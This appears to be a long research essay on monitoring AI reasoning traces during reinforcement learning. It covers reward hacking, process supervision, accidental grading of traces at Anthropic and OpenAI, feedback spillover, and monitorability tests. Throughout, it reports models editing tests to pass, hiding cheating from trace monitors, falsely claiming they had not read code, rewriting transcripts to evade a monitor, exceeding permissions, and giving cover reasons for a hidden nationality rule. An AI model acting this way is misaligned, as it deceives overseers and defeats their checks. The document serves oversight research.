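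When GPT-4o read the traces as well as the actions, it caught 95% of the hacks overall (93% of the first and 97% of the second). When it saw only the actions and outputs, it caught 60% overall (40% and 80%). Of the cases it flagged, 77% contained one of the two hacks when it could read traces, compared with 81% when it couldn't. Both figures understate its precision, because it was looking for any misbehaviour and other real hacks count as mistakes here. But the two hacks were extremely common, which keeps the share of false alarms low.

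The monitor also flagged hacks that worked only on particular problems, such as recovering a reference solution accidentally left in the environment. It flagged the first widespread hack at about the same time as the researchers noticed it, and the second before they did. The researchers then repaired the environments. They say they have found few hacks the monitor didn't flag, but they hadn't yet searched systematically, so the 95% figure applies only to the two hacks they already knew about.

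### The same kind of monitor inside the reward

Baker and colleagues then trained a less advanced model in the same kind of coding environment. They deliberately made it possible for the model to edit the tests and the testing software, although its instructions told it not to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed all the tests but failed at least one after they undid the changes to the tests. This measure misses other ways of cheating, but from reading the outputs, they judged that editing the tests was the easiest hack for the model to learn.

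In the ordinary run, the reward depended only on passing the tests. Cheating increased steadily, and by halfway through training a GPT-4o monitor that read only the reasoning traces caught almost all of it. In the other run, the model earned the reward only if it passed the tests and didn't trigger the monitor. This model cheated less and produced more genuine solutions, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's detection rate fell to nearly zero. In a typical example, the trace read like ordinary debugging, and then the model changed a test so that it would pass regardless of what the code did.

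The researchers could see this only because they measured cheating separately. If they had relied on the monitor alone, the second model would have looked almost perfectly honest and the first very dishonest.

The researchers also tried using the monitor as a filter after training, which they call rejection sampling. A model writes solutions to a task until the monitor accepts one, up to a limit of 32. Early in training, the model with the penalty gave more genuine solutions under this filter than the ordinary model, and cheating was equally rare among the two models' accepted solutions. About a quarter of the way through training, the share of accepted solutions that cheated began to rise quickly for the penalised model but stayed low for the ordinary one. The filter also had a drawback for the ordinary model, which midway through training often failed to produce an acceptable solution in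 32 attempts.

The early improvement and later decline match the pattern in the example with 16 outputs. The experiment also had features that make concealment easy. Changing a test takes little planning, so c was probably small. The monitor had no access to the model's actions, so d₀ was close to zero for any hack that the trace didn't mention. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such simple hacks could escape detection only for this reason, and add that complex hacks may be harder to carry out without explicit reasoning. Their result shows that penalising traces can lead a model to conceal misbehaviour in realistic training tasks, but it doesn't show how much concealment would occur if the grader also read the code or if the misbehaviour needed a long plan.

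OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), the company's summary of the work, recommended that developers avoid strong optimisation pressure on traces, meaning training that directly makes some kinds of trace more likely than others. It granted that light pressure could make models more capable and better behaved, but warned that developers would struggle to tell when a model had begun to hide its intent. This warning matters more than exactly when concealment appeared. A developer with a reliable measure of cheating could stop training in time, but could also use that measure in the reward and not train on the trace at all.

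### The case for rewarding steps

That experiment penalised traces that revealed misbehaviour. Rewarding good reasoning is a more attractive idea, and many researchers had wanted to do it. If the reward depends only on the final answer, every token in a 200-step trace gets the same credit, including those in a wrong step that didn't affect the answer. The model that gave a hypotenuse as 16 and then used 13 would get full marks. Process supervision, which gives feedback on individual steps, can mark the 16 as wrong. Baker and colleagues note that earlier studies disagreed about whether process supervision made models more capable, but mostly agreed that it made them safer and easier to interpret. The research organisation Ought called process supervision "safety by construction".

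The best-known early evidence is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI. They paid people to label steps in mathematics solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral, and collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They used the labels to train a process reward model, which estimates whether each step is correct. They then generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems and used the reward model to choose one. The chosen solution was right for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for picking the most common answer.

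Lightman and colleagues showed that step labels help to select answers. They did not train the generator against the reward model, so it was not rewarded for writing solutions that scored well. The result is good evidence for checking steps when choosing among finished outputs, but weak evidence about what a model would write after months of training on the scores. The labels are also expensive. A million traces of 200 steps each contain 250 times as many steps as people labelled for that study.

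Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues, also at OpenAI, did include readability in the reward. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), they trained a strong model, the prover, to write solutions to school-level word problems, and a weaker model, the verifier, to judge whether the solutions were correct. The prover was rewarded for convincing the verifier, in some rounds with correct solutions (the "helpful" role) and in others with wrong ones (the "sneaky" role). The verifier then trained on both kinds of solution, which made it harder to fool in the next round.

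As training went on, people with limited time judged the helpful solutions more accurately, although nobody had trained the prover on human judgements. Training for correct answers alone made solutions harder for people to check. However, the readable prover achieved only about half of the improvement in accuracy that training for correctness alone produced.

This design is safer than a fixed grader in one respect, because the verifier keeps training on attempts to mislead it. But it requires knowing the correct answer to every training problem, so that a convincing wrong solution counts against the helpful prover. Nobody has such an answer key for whether an agent acted with good intentions. A solution that a person can follow easily also may not show how the model reached its answer. A mathematician who finds a result by trial and error may publish a short proof that mentions none of it.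 The proof is just as good, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know how the mathematician found the result.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on step rewards

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 and abandoned them. In its 2025 paper, the company explains that a single step is hard to define in general reasoning, and that it is harder still to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels weren't reliable enough, and human labeling couldn't match the scale of training. DeepSeek also says reward hacking is inevitable once a learned model scores the steps, and that retraining the scorer in response takes more computing and complicates the whole process. The company still found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search, but not worth the additional computing in large-scale reinforcement learning.

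DeepSeek gives these reasons briefly and without measurements, so they reflect its experience rather than a controlled comparison. Still, its distinction between ranking and training fits the other evidence. Lightman and colleagues succeeded with ranking, and in the OpenAI experiment the filter worked best on the model that hadn't trained against it. DeepSeek's word "inevitable" may be too strong for graders that keep learning, as the verifier did.

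Labelling each step right or wrong also works less well for reasoning models than for tidy solutions, because a long reasoning trace contains guesses, abandoned attempts and corrections. Penalising every false statement would discourage the model from writing down wrong ideas before rejecting them, and a monitor needs to see that text. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could apply process supervision to only part of a trace, but they didn't test this.

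### Rewarding a model for depending on its steps

A developer could also reward the connection between trace and answer, without judging what the trace contains. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, build a causal check into training in this way. The model writes a trace T for a question q. A second model, the editor, alters an operation in it, for example by changing a plus sign to a minus sign, which gives T′. A verifying program confirms that the original trace was valid and that the edited one isn't. The model then reads the edited trace, and the training procedure compares its two distributions of answers. It minimises

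−log P(correct answer | q, T) − μ · KL[ P(A | q, T), P(A | q, T′) ]

where μ sets the weight of the second term. The first term rewards the right answer. The second rewards the model for changing its answer when the trace is broken, using the KL divergence that Bogdan and colleagues used to measure a step's influence.

The method adds 8.7% to the computation for training, which looks small compared with the computation needed to test every step. The increase is small partly because the model reads one edited version of each trace and doesn't continue the reasoning from the edit. Akter and colleagues also apply the new term to only some of the tokens. They hope this training will reduce the need to test each of 200 steps.

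The main measure is the share of correctly answered questions on which a logical edit changes the answer. On GSM8K word problems, this share was 22.4% after ordinary fine-tuning, 45.7% after process supervision, 52.3% with a process reward model and 85.1% with the new method. Accuracy was 81.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 80.5% with the new method. Results were similar on logic puzzles and on questions that require combining several documents, where the share was above 80% and accuracy fell by about one point. The main experiments used Llama-2-13B and GPT-3.5-class models, which are several generations old and don't write the long traces that reasoning models do.

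### Faithful, or only sensitive to edits

The training procedure rewards models for changing their answers when someone edits the trace, and the main measure is how often they do so. Its rise from 22.4% to 85.1% therefore shows that the models learned the behaviour they were rewarded for. Showing that the traces had become more faithful would also require better results on some other test.

Akter and colleagues note that a model could respond to a fixed set of swaps with a superficial rule, such as ignoring plus signs. With fixed swaps, sensitivity on GSM8K reached 71.3%, and they describe that version as vulnerable to gaming. The trained editor, which varies its changes, raised sensitivity to 85.1%. On kinds of edit absent from training, sensitivity was between 64% and 76%, well above the ordinary model's 22.4%. This is good evidence that the models didn't simply memorise swaps, but it doesn't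 rule out a more general habit of changing the answer whenever a line looks wrong. A model that worked out every answer internally and had this habit would score very well, though its trace would contribute nothing to the answers it gave in normal use.

Another difficulty appears in one of Akter and colleagues' examples, where an edit leaves the line "20 + 8 = 12" in the trace. The ordinary model still answers 12, and the model with the new training answers 28. Akter and colleagues take this as proof that the second model depends on its trace. But if the question calls for subtracting 8 from 20, 12 is the right answer, and the ordinary model may have detected the wrong sign and disregarded it. As in the tests that planted errors, the result doesn't distinguish a model that corrects a mistake in its trace from one that ignores the trace altogether. The new training also penalizes the correction,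 although someone who relies on a model for medical or engineering work would usually prefer one that recovers from its mistakes.

The same pressure discourages double-checking. A trace with a good second check survives a single edit, so the model gets less reward for it than for a trace where everything depends on one line. Akter and colleagues found that their approach does worse than older measures of faithfulness in some cases with redundant reasoning, which make up between 4.7% and 7.3% of the total.

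Even a perfectly sensitive model could leave out something that mattered, such as the hint behind the false perimeter in the triangle example. The training can make answers depend on what the model writes, but it doesn't reward completeness, which matters more for a monitor than that dependence. Baker and colleagues propose calling a trace faithful to a particular behaviour if it contains all the information needed to predict that behaviour. A trace can fail this standard even if the answer depends on every line.

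The idea is still worth pursuing. If training really made a model need its written steps, working without them would become harder and c would rise, which could make honest work the best option without anyone penalising suspicious sentences. To find out whether training had this effect, researchers would have to use tests that played no part in it, such as whether the model discloses hints more often or whether patching its activations also changes its answers. Patching would be especially informative because Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found that editing the text suggested more dependence than patching did, even in models that nobody had trained to respond to edits.

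### Graders that can't see the trace

By contrast, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. Another of its guidelines is that developers should tune graders to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment. The guidelines come from OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. They cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI presents them as provisional.

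The two guidelines work together. A grader that can't see the trace flags open and concealed misbehaviour at the same rate, so d equals d₀ and the model gains nothing by concealing misbehaviour. Concealed misbehaviour then earns c less than open misbehaviour, whatever the penalty. Giving the grader a better view of the model's actions raises both rates and reduces the reward for both kinds of misbehaviour. A separate monitor can still read every trace, as long as its verdicts don't affect the reward.

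The policy works less well where actions reveal little. In the frontier training run, the monitor with access only to actions caught 80% of the instances of one hack and 40% of the other. With those rates as a rough guide, and with b = 1 and λ = 2, the first hack would earn −0.6, so training would discourage it. The second would earn +0.2, so training would make it more common, even though a monitor with access to the traces would catch 93% of it. Anyone reading that monitor's alerts would know about the hack and could quote the model's plan for it, but the policy would prevent them from lowering the reward on that evidence.

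Developers can also repair the environment so that the hack stops working, as OpenAI did with both widespread hacks, or write a test that detects it from the code alone. They can block the action when the model is in use. If they want users to see the reasoning, OpenAI suggests having a separate model write a cleaned-up summary, so that the trace needn't follow the rules for public text. These measures don't help much when only the reasoning is at fault. A model that reaches the right diagnosis through a false claim about the patient gets full reward, and outcome training reinforces the false claim along with the diagnosis.

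Developers who leave reasoning traces out of the reward may have to accept slightly less capable models or more expensive use, which Baker and colleagues call a "monitorability tax". In their experiment, the model trained with the penalty did solve more tasks honestly. Developers who hide traces from their graders forgo that improvement to keep traces that show the remaining misbehaviour. By the standard in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model that states its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that omits it, so an alarming trace can be a sign that monitoring still works.

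Keeping graders from seeing the traces is also harder than it sounds. In some of the training of recent OpenAI models, graders read the traces by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines the episode from outside the company. Even when graders don't see the traces, someone has to act on what the monitor finds. If a model writes in thousands of traces that it will fake a result, and the grader sees only a plausible result, each rewarded fake makes the next one more likely until a person changes the task.

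## Pressure on traces that nobody intended

A developer can decide to keep reasoning traces out of the reward and still end up training on them. A programming error may pass the trace to the grader. A penalty on the answer may also change the trace. The developer may keep the training environments whose traces look clean and repair the rest. Korbak and colleagues describe another case, in which the people who rate a model's answers also see its traces. A reward model trained on those ratings learns from people's reactions to the traces, even though it never reads them.

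Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, describes other pressures that don't come from checking. Long traces cost money, so developers have a reason to penalise length, which may push a model towards a private shorthand. Rewarding only right answers also does nothing directly to keep the reasoning readable. Many developers penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Schulz expects this penalty to slow any drift in vocabulary, but warns that it could also make hidden meanings in ordinary-looking text more likely, because it wouldn't detect them.

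In 2025, arguments about unintended pressure on traces were mostly about what could happen. In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that graders had been reading traces in the companies' own training runs.

### Graders that read traces by mistake

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its published evaluation of Claude Opus 4.5, clarifying that it had continued not to train on the model's chain of thought. Four months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the traces in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (individual attempts at a training task). The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

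The 8% is the share of episodes in which the reward code received the trace, whether or not the trace affected the reward. A program that only compares the final answer with a solution doesn't favour any kind of reasoning, even if it receives the whole trace. But in some of these episodes the reward code included preference models, which score how good a text seems, and Anthropic accepts that the error would have applied some supervision to the traces.

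Anthropic doesn't know whether the error changed how Mythos reasons, but thinks it plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to complete a side task without a monitor noticing, the success rate on transcripts with long traces rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos. Mythos is also much more capable than its predecessors, and that alone could explain the rise. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic would need to compare Mythos with a copy trained without the error.

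The company had exposed traces to graders before. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a separate error that affected fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, concentrated near the end of training. Graders could also see traces during the training of Claude Opus 4, apparently because the company hadn't decided whether to avoid this. Redwood speculates that many groups were building training environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It also praises OpenAI for seemingly keeping its traces free of such pressure.

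OpenAI then found the same kind of mistake in its earlier training runs, using a system it had built to automatically detect training on traces. *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a community post about the announcement of 7 May 2026, lists the affected models as GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the mini models GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was unaffected. The newsletter Ninzaverse describes the detector as a bot that first alerts the researcher responsible in private, then posts the case in a company-wide channel.

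The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories, the full records of the model's work on its training tasks. OpenAI fixed the faulty connections between traces and rewards and asked Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research to review its analysis.

### What OpenAI's evidence rules out

OpenAI concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have made the traces substantially less useful to monitors. Redwood Research describes two lines of evidence for this. First, OpenAI compared graders that could see the trace with graders that couldn't, and found no easily measured difference in the rewards they gave. Second, OpenAI's monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can tell from the traces what a model is doing, stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not GPT-5.4 Thinking, and again found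 the score unaffected.

Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI. Its reviewer writes that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. A large effect on the grader or the traces would have shown up in these comparisons, but a rare one might not have.

Suppose the model mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers the reward in exactly those cases. The share of all trajectories that receive this penalty is

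1.5% × 0.1% = 0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015,

or 15 in a million. (The review prints the result as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too high. That figure would be right if the trace changed the grader's verdict in 1% of the affected trajectories, a possibility that Redwood also considers.) Over the course of training, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal. The rest of its reasoning would stay the same, and so would its monitorability score.

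OpenAI's comparison of graders would probably miss this. A grader that could see the trace agreed with one that couldn't about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. Redwood thinks such a change of prompt could plausibly alter 3% of verdicts. If so, ordinary disagreements would hide an effect of 1%, and certainly one of 0.1%. Even a tester who knew that the baseline was exactly 3% would need roughly 230,000 comparisons to distinguish it reliably from 3.1%.

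Penalising fifteen trajectories in a million can still amount to a lot of training. Redwood guesses that the full run may have involved ten trillion tokens. If the penalised share is the same for tokens as for trajectories, about 150 million tokens came from penalised trajectories, which is equivalent to 15,000 trajectories of 10,000 tokens each. Much smaller experiments have removed a topic from a model's traces with a similar number of episodes, though the penalty in those experiments applied to something the model said often.

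The method for calculating updates could also magnify a small effect. Redwood assumes that the pressure on a trace is proportional to the trace's share of the variation in reward, an assumption it says holds for simple training methods with small updates. DeepSeek's method rescales rewards within each group of outputs. With this rescaling, if the outputs in a group would otherwise have tied, lowering the reward for one of them because of its trace has the same effect on training however small the deduction. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI rescales rewards this way.

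### OpenAI's reply about scale

OpenAI responded to the worry about scale by testing how much grading it takes to change traces. It trained models with graders that deliberately responded to some property of the trace, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, and found that various amounts of reinforcement learning were not enough to change the properties it studied. In all but one of the experiments, the pressure affected more samples than the accidental grading had in any released model, including GPT-5.4 Thinking.

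Redwood calls this compelling evidence for the properties that OpenAI tested. It is less informative about a rare admission of a bad goal, because different properties of a trace may change at different speeds. A model always expresses some degree of confidence, so training can adjust that in every episode. Training has far fewer chances to change an admission that appears once in a thousand traces, but the admission may also be easier to drop, since the model can leave it out without any loss. Redwood would like OpenAI to repeat the experiments with properties of this kind.

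OpenAI's staff told the reviewer that they thought the power-seeking scenario was unlikely, but couldn't share their reasons. Staff, or models searching for anomalies, may have read enough trajectories to notice an admission that appears in only one of every thousand. The total amount of reinforcement learning is also a commercial secret. Someone who trusts OpenAI's unpublished evidence will find its conclusion very reasonable, but the reviewer says the post wouldn't convince a reader who suspected the company of selecting favourable results.

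Redwood's reviewer estimates a roughly 3% chance that the grading suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or other worrying content. Even if it did, he expects that the traces would usually reveal an attempt to do something damaging, because the model would still have to plan it. The greater loss would be early evidence, such as a stray sentence that might have revealed a bad goal. Without that evidence, the developer could go on to train the next model on this one's output.

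He also thinks it is a mistake to focus only on accidental grading, since other pressures on traces may have a larger effect. These include penalties on outputs, which nearly every developer uses.

### Penalties on answers that change the trace

A grader can affect the trace without reading it. The research note *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT* (2025) calls this feedback spillover and proposes two causes. One, which it calls parametric spillover, is that the same parameters produce the trace and the answer, so an update that makes a phrase less likely in the answer can also make it less likely in the trace.

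The other cause, conditional spillover, would operate even if the two texts came from different models. An answer depends on the trace before it, so a trace that mentions cheating makes an answer that mentions cheating more likely. Suppose a model cheats equally often with two kinds of trace. When the trace describes the cheating, the answer also mentions it 60% of the time. When the trace leaves it out, the answer mentions it 10% of the time. If each mention in an answer costs 2 points, the average penalties are

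trace describes the cheating: 0.6 × 2 = 1.2

trace leaves it out: 0.1 × 2 = 0.2

A trace that doesn't mention the misbehaviour earns one point more than one that does, so training favours it. OpenAI recommends hiding traces from graders so that open and concealed misbehaviour carry the same risk of a penalty. Conditional spillover can make open misbehaviour riskier again, because a model that writes about it in its trace is more likely to reveal it in its answer, which graders still see.

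The researchers tested spillover on Qwen3-4B with text puzzles. In one, the model had to work out which objects activate a detector. The researchers penalised the word "detector" in the answer but not in the trace, and in some runs the word disappeared from the trace too. This is a clear case of spillover, but a model can avoid a word and still express the same thought.

A second experiment produced behaviour closer to concealment. The task was to find the size of the largest island in a grid and submit it to a checking program. The researchers had changed the program's stored solution so that no honest answer would pass, so the model could succeed only by reading that solution in the program's file or by altering the program. When the researchers penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the answers, the phrase almost vanished from the traces. The model still read the solution from the variable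 of that name and passed as often as before.

To check that this wasn't only a matter of vocabulary, they replaced the banned phrase with a judge, GPT-4.1 mini, which penalised any mention of reading the program's code. They gave the judge the model's short explanation but not its trace or commands. Mentions became less common in both the explanations and the traces. In most attempts, the model read the code and claimed in the same turn that it couldn't. Its pass rate was 11 percentage points lower than that of models trained without the penalty.

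That cost may come from short training, so it may not mean that competitive pressure would favour more open models. The main runs lasted 10,000 episodes and had an average pass rate of 82.6%. When one of the researchers later extended a run to 40,000 episodes, its pass rate reached 87% and the judge found even less to object to in the trace. The researchers also say these results took little effort, since the two banned phrases were the first they tried.

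However, the tasks were built to reward concealment. Cheating was the only way to pass, it earned full reward, and the penalty applied only to talking about it. A grader that looked at the commands could have penalised the cheating itself. Developers who worry about spillover should therefore prefer graders that judge what a model did over those that judge how its answer sounds. This is harder for qualities such as politeness or tact, which exist only in the wording.

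The researchers also tried using one model to write the trace and another to write the answer. This sometimes kept the word "detector" in the trace, but the results varied greatly between runs. The two models share no parameters, but the second still reads what the first wrote, so conditional spillover remains.

*Learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises* reports that penalties on outputs alone can also change traces on tasks that weren't part of the training. This spillover may be considerable in commercial models too. One researcher at Redwood suspects that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning in their traces than OpenAI's do, and that Anthropic's training is largely responsible, but doesn't think the accidental exposures are the main cause. Anthropic's models don't separate thinking from answering very strictly and sometimes think in the answer, so training that improves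 the answers may also affect the thinking. This is a guess about two companies' private methods, but it's consistent with the small experiments.

### Habits inherited from earlier models

Developers often start training a new model by having it imitate text from older ones, including their traces. The new model then starts with the habits that earlier rewards produced, even if none of its own graders reads a trace. Anthropic says that Mythos, early in its training, learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from models before them, going back to some that had incentives to minimise harmful content in their reasoning.

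Anthropic also filtered some of these transcripts with tools that could read the traces. A filter gives no reward, but it determines which examples the new model imitates. If the filter removes transcripts in which a model writes about cheating but keeps those in which a model cheats without writing about it, the new model learns from the second kind.

OpenAI also sometimes trains models on the output of earlier ones, according to Redwood, which worries that faults in old traces will be hard to find later. The accidental grading of GPT-5.4 Thinking could therefore affect a later model whose own training had no such error. A commenter on Redwood's review adds that this could happen even if the earlier model hid nothing, because imitating many tidy traces could teach a new model that traces should look tidy. The commenter doubts that this matters much if the imitation comes before reinforcement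 learning.

### Keeping whatever looks clean

When a monitor finds a model exploiting a flaw in a training environment, it makes sense to repair the environment. Korbak and colleagues point out that such repairs can also put pressure on traces over several training runs, a process they compare to evolution.

Suppose 100 environments contain a flaw that the model exploits. The model writes down what it's doing in 80 of them and doesn't in the other 20. The monitor flags 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, and the developer repairs every flagged environment.

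| | Open | Silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws at the start | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Flagged and repaired | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| Remaining | 8 | 18 | 26 |

The repairs remove about three quarters of the flaws, but 69% of those that remain are silent, compared with 20% before the repairs. The next model will train on the remaining flaws. If the monitor gives the same verdicts again, it will find nothing, and the developer may conclude that the cheating has stopped.

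A developer who trains several versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest flags also selects for traces that avoid flags. Schulz puts choices of training method and architecture in the same category when they rely on a monitor's findings. A single choice applies little pressure. Picking one of eight versions conveys at most three bits of information about what the monitor flags, whereas a grader in the reward gives feedback on every episode. The risk comes from making hundreds of such choices with the same monitor.

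In an experiment, Anthropic took transcripts of cheating that its training monitor reliably detected and asked Mythos to rewrite them to be harder to detect. When Mythos had one attempt at each transcript, none fell below the threshold for a severe issue. When it had up to ten rounds of five versions each, and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% did. Anthropic regards the second setting as unrealistically hard because it doesn't train against this monitor. Repairing environments also gives a model much less information than showing it the monitor's reasoning, so the 40% result is more a reason for concern than a forecast.

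Anthropic tries to limit selection by separating the discovery of a problem from the work of fixing it. Its training monitors, audits and deployment monitors serve as a final test. When one of them reveals a problem, staff build a simple evaluation that recreates it and use that to compare possible fixes. The training data for the fix come from a third source. After early versions of Mythos exceeded their permissions during internal use, the company added environments that penalise this behaviour but give no reward for finishing the task, so a model can't gain anything there by breaking the rules quietly. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitors still influence training indirectly, which is hard to avoid if staff are to act on the results.

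### Phrases that training leaves behind

Some text in a trace, called vestigial reasoning, contributes nothing to the answer and is not there to conceal anything. It consists of phrases that became common because they once accompanied rewarded answers, and that remained after they were no longer necessary.

Training can produce such phrases because it credits every token of a successful output. Suppose half of a model's traces for loan applications contain the phrase "a minor concern", and 60% of the outputs with the phrase are right, compared with 40% of the others. Under DeepSeek's formula, a right answer has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. Outputs with the phrase have an average advantage of 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, and the others −0.2, so the phrase becomes more common. Later the model may learn to find the right answer without the phrase. But once every output in a group is right, they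 all have the same reward and an advantage of zero, so training does not remove the phrase.

The loan example comes from *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study that rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for approving every Canadian applicant and rejecting every American. After about 150 training steps, the model followed this rule in about 99.5% of new cases. Nationality appeared in 43.9% of its responses, hardly more than the 42.8% before training. It was usually mentioned in a summary of the application, and the model never gave it as a reason.

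Instead, the model gave financial reasons in its traces, and these changed with the applicant. For two applications that differed only in nationality, it called a yearly deficit of $1,090 minor for the Canadian and a serious risk for the American. No grader had penalised mentioning nationality. One explanation is that the model rarely cited nationality at the start, so training had few examples to reinforce. When the researchers tried other rules, such as approving applicants by age or occupation, training tended to make the model cite a reason more often if citing it had previously gone along with right answers, and less often if it hadn't. Both effects were small.

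The evidence is mixed on whether the financial reasoning was empty. The researchers took 1,200 responses that didn't mention nationality, changed the applicant's nationality in the prompt, kept the old trace and asked for a new recommendation. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so the model mostly followed the trace and ignored the changed prompt. In a later test, the trained model had to answer without a trace, and its accuracy fell only slightly. The model could evidently base its decision either directly on nationality or on an argument that nationality had already slanted.

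Someone who read the Canadian's trace would think the small deficit explained the approval. A causal check might support that explanation, because replacing the argument with the one written for the American could well change the recommendation. Comparing the two applications reveals the real rule, which no test confined to a single trace would do.

Leftover phrases can also mislead in the opposite direction. A tester who finds that a long series of checks has no influence on the answer may suspect a cover story when the checks are only a habit. The ordinary-looking debugging that OpenAI's penalised model wrote before it changed the tests may have been such a habit. A penalty on length would remove some of this text, but it would also reward the model for packing more meaning into fewer words.

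### What a developer should log

The most useful record is the exact input each grader received, together with the grader's version and instructions. A design document stating that graders can't see traces doesn't help if the code passes traces to them. Redwood estimates that inspecting 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught Anthropic's 8% error. By the same calculation, errors quickly become harder to catch this way as they get smaller.

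| Share of inputs that contain a trace | Chance that 100 inputs include one | Inputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos) | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for the earlier Opus 4.6 error) | 1% | about 30,000 |

Once the inputs are stored, a program can search all of them for text from the traces, so a developer needn't rely on a sample. People should still read some of the inputs, because a program may miss a trace that another model has summarised or reformatted. Redwood suggests giving extra attention to influential parts of training, such as the end. It guesses that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 would have taken a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching such errors before training would have taken one person about two weeks.

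Redwood also proposes a causal test of the grader. A developer changes only the trace in an episode and checks whether the reward changes by more than the grader's usual variation. This finds exposure even when nobody knows how the trace reached the grader. It would also help with the rare admissions that OpenAI's comparison could have missed, because a developer can insert a sentence mentioning a power-seeking goal into a thousand stored traces and measure how the grader responds, without waiting for a model to write one.

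To estimate the size of an exposure, a developer needs to know how many episodes were affected, which environments they came from and when in the training run they occurred. The developer also needs scores for the same episodes with and without the trace. Redwood recommends reporting the average difference between the two scores, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. If that ratio is 0.01 and ten million episodes were exposed, Redwood's linear approximation puts the pressure at about the same level as 100,000 episodes in which only the trace determined the reward.

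The average can miss rare, large effects. If a grader lowers the reward by two standard deviations because of the trace in one episode out of a thousand, and the trace has no effect in the rest, the average effect is only 0.002 standard deviations. The developer should therefore also record the largest individual differences and read the traces behind them. Saved copies of the model from before and after the affected stage let the developer repeat the training with the error removed, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4 Instant.

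Pressure from imitation or selection doesn't appear in grader logs. For imitated text, a developer should record which model wrote each transcript, which filters the transcript passed, and whether those filters read the trace. For selection, the developer should record every environment repaired or removed and every model version rejected, along with the monitor finding behind each decision. If most of those decisions were based on one monitor that reads traces, a drop in its flags is poor evidence that the model behaves better, and the developer needs a measure that wasn't used in those decisions.

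## Testing whether traces still carry information

Checking each step of a model's reasoning can find only problems that appear in the written steps. If a model decides to fake a result without writing about it, its trace can pass every check. A developer therefore needs a separate test, in which researchers already know what the trace should reveal and measure whether a monitor can find it.

That test has to be held out, meaning that nobody uses its results to compute rewards, decide which environments to repair, or choose between model versions. Otherwise training and selection can raise the score without making the traces more informative.

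### Giving the monitor something known to find

In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI assembled such a test from 13 evaluations. They define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of a model's actions, such as whether the model is doing harm. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model. For example, a model whose trace is in French is unmonitorable for a monitor that can't read French. The definition doesn't require faithfulness, so a trace can omit most of the model's computation and still score well if the monitor can predict the property from it.

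The hard part is checking the monitor's verdicts, since nobody can look up whether a hint influenced a model. Guan and colleagues use three kinds of evaluation to get around this.

An intervention evaluation runs the same question with and without a change to the prompt, such as an added hint. If the model's behaviour shifts, the change caused the shift, and the monitor should find evidence of the change's influence in the trace. Some of these evaluations reuse the artificial professor hint. Others are closer to real requests, such as diagnosing a patient whose notes may include the patient's own theory of the illness. In both conditions, the researchers tell the monitor that the model received the change, so the monitor can't score well just by detecting which prompts contain it.

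A process evaluation uses problems that can be solved in very few ways. In one, a muon travels 1,000 metres before it decays, and the model has to work out the muon's speed from its average lifetime. Experts listed three routes to the answer: the invariance of the spacetime interval, the Lorentz factor, or time dilation combined with hyperbolic identities. If a model gets the right answer and the monitor can't recognise any of these routes in the trace, the trace has probably left out the reasoning. This inference depends on the experts' list being complete, and a future model might find a route they missed.

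An outcome-property evaluation uses behaviour that can be identified from the result. For example, researchers give a model coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. If the tests pass anyway, the model must have cheated, and a monitor reading the trace should be able to predict this.

### How the score works

Guan and colleagues score the monitor with a measure they call g-mean²:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

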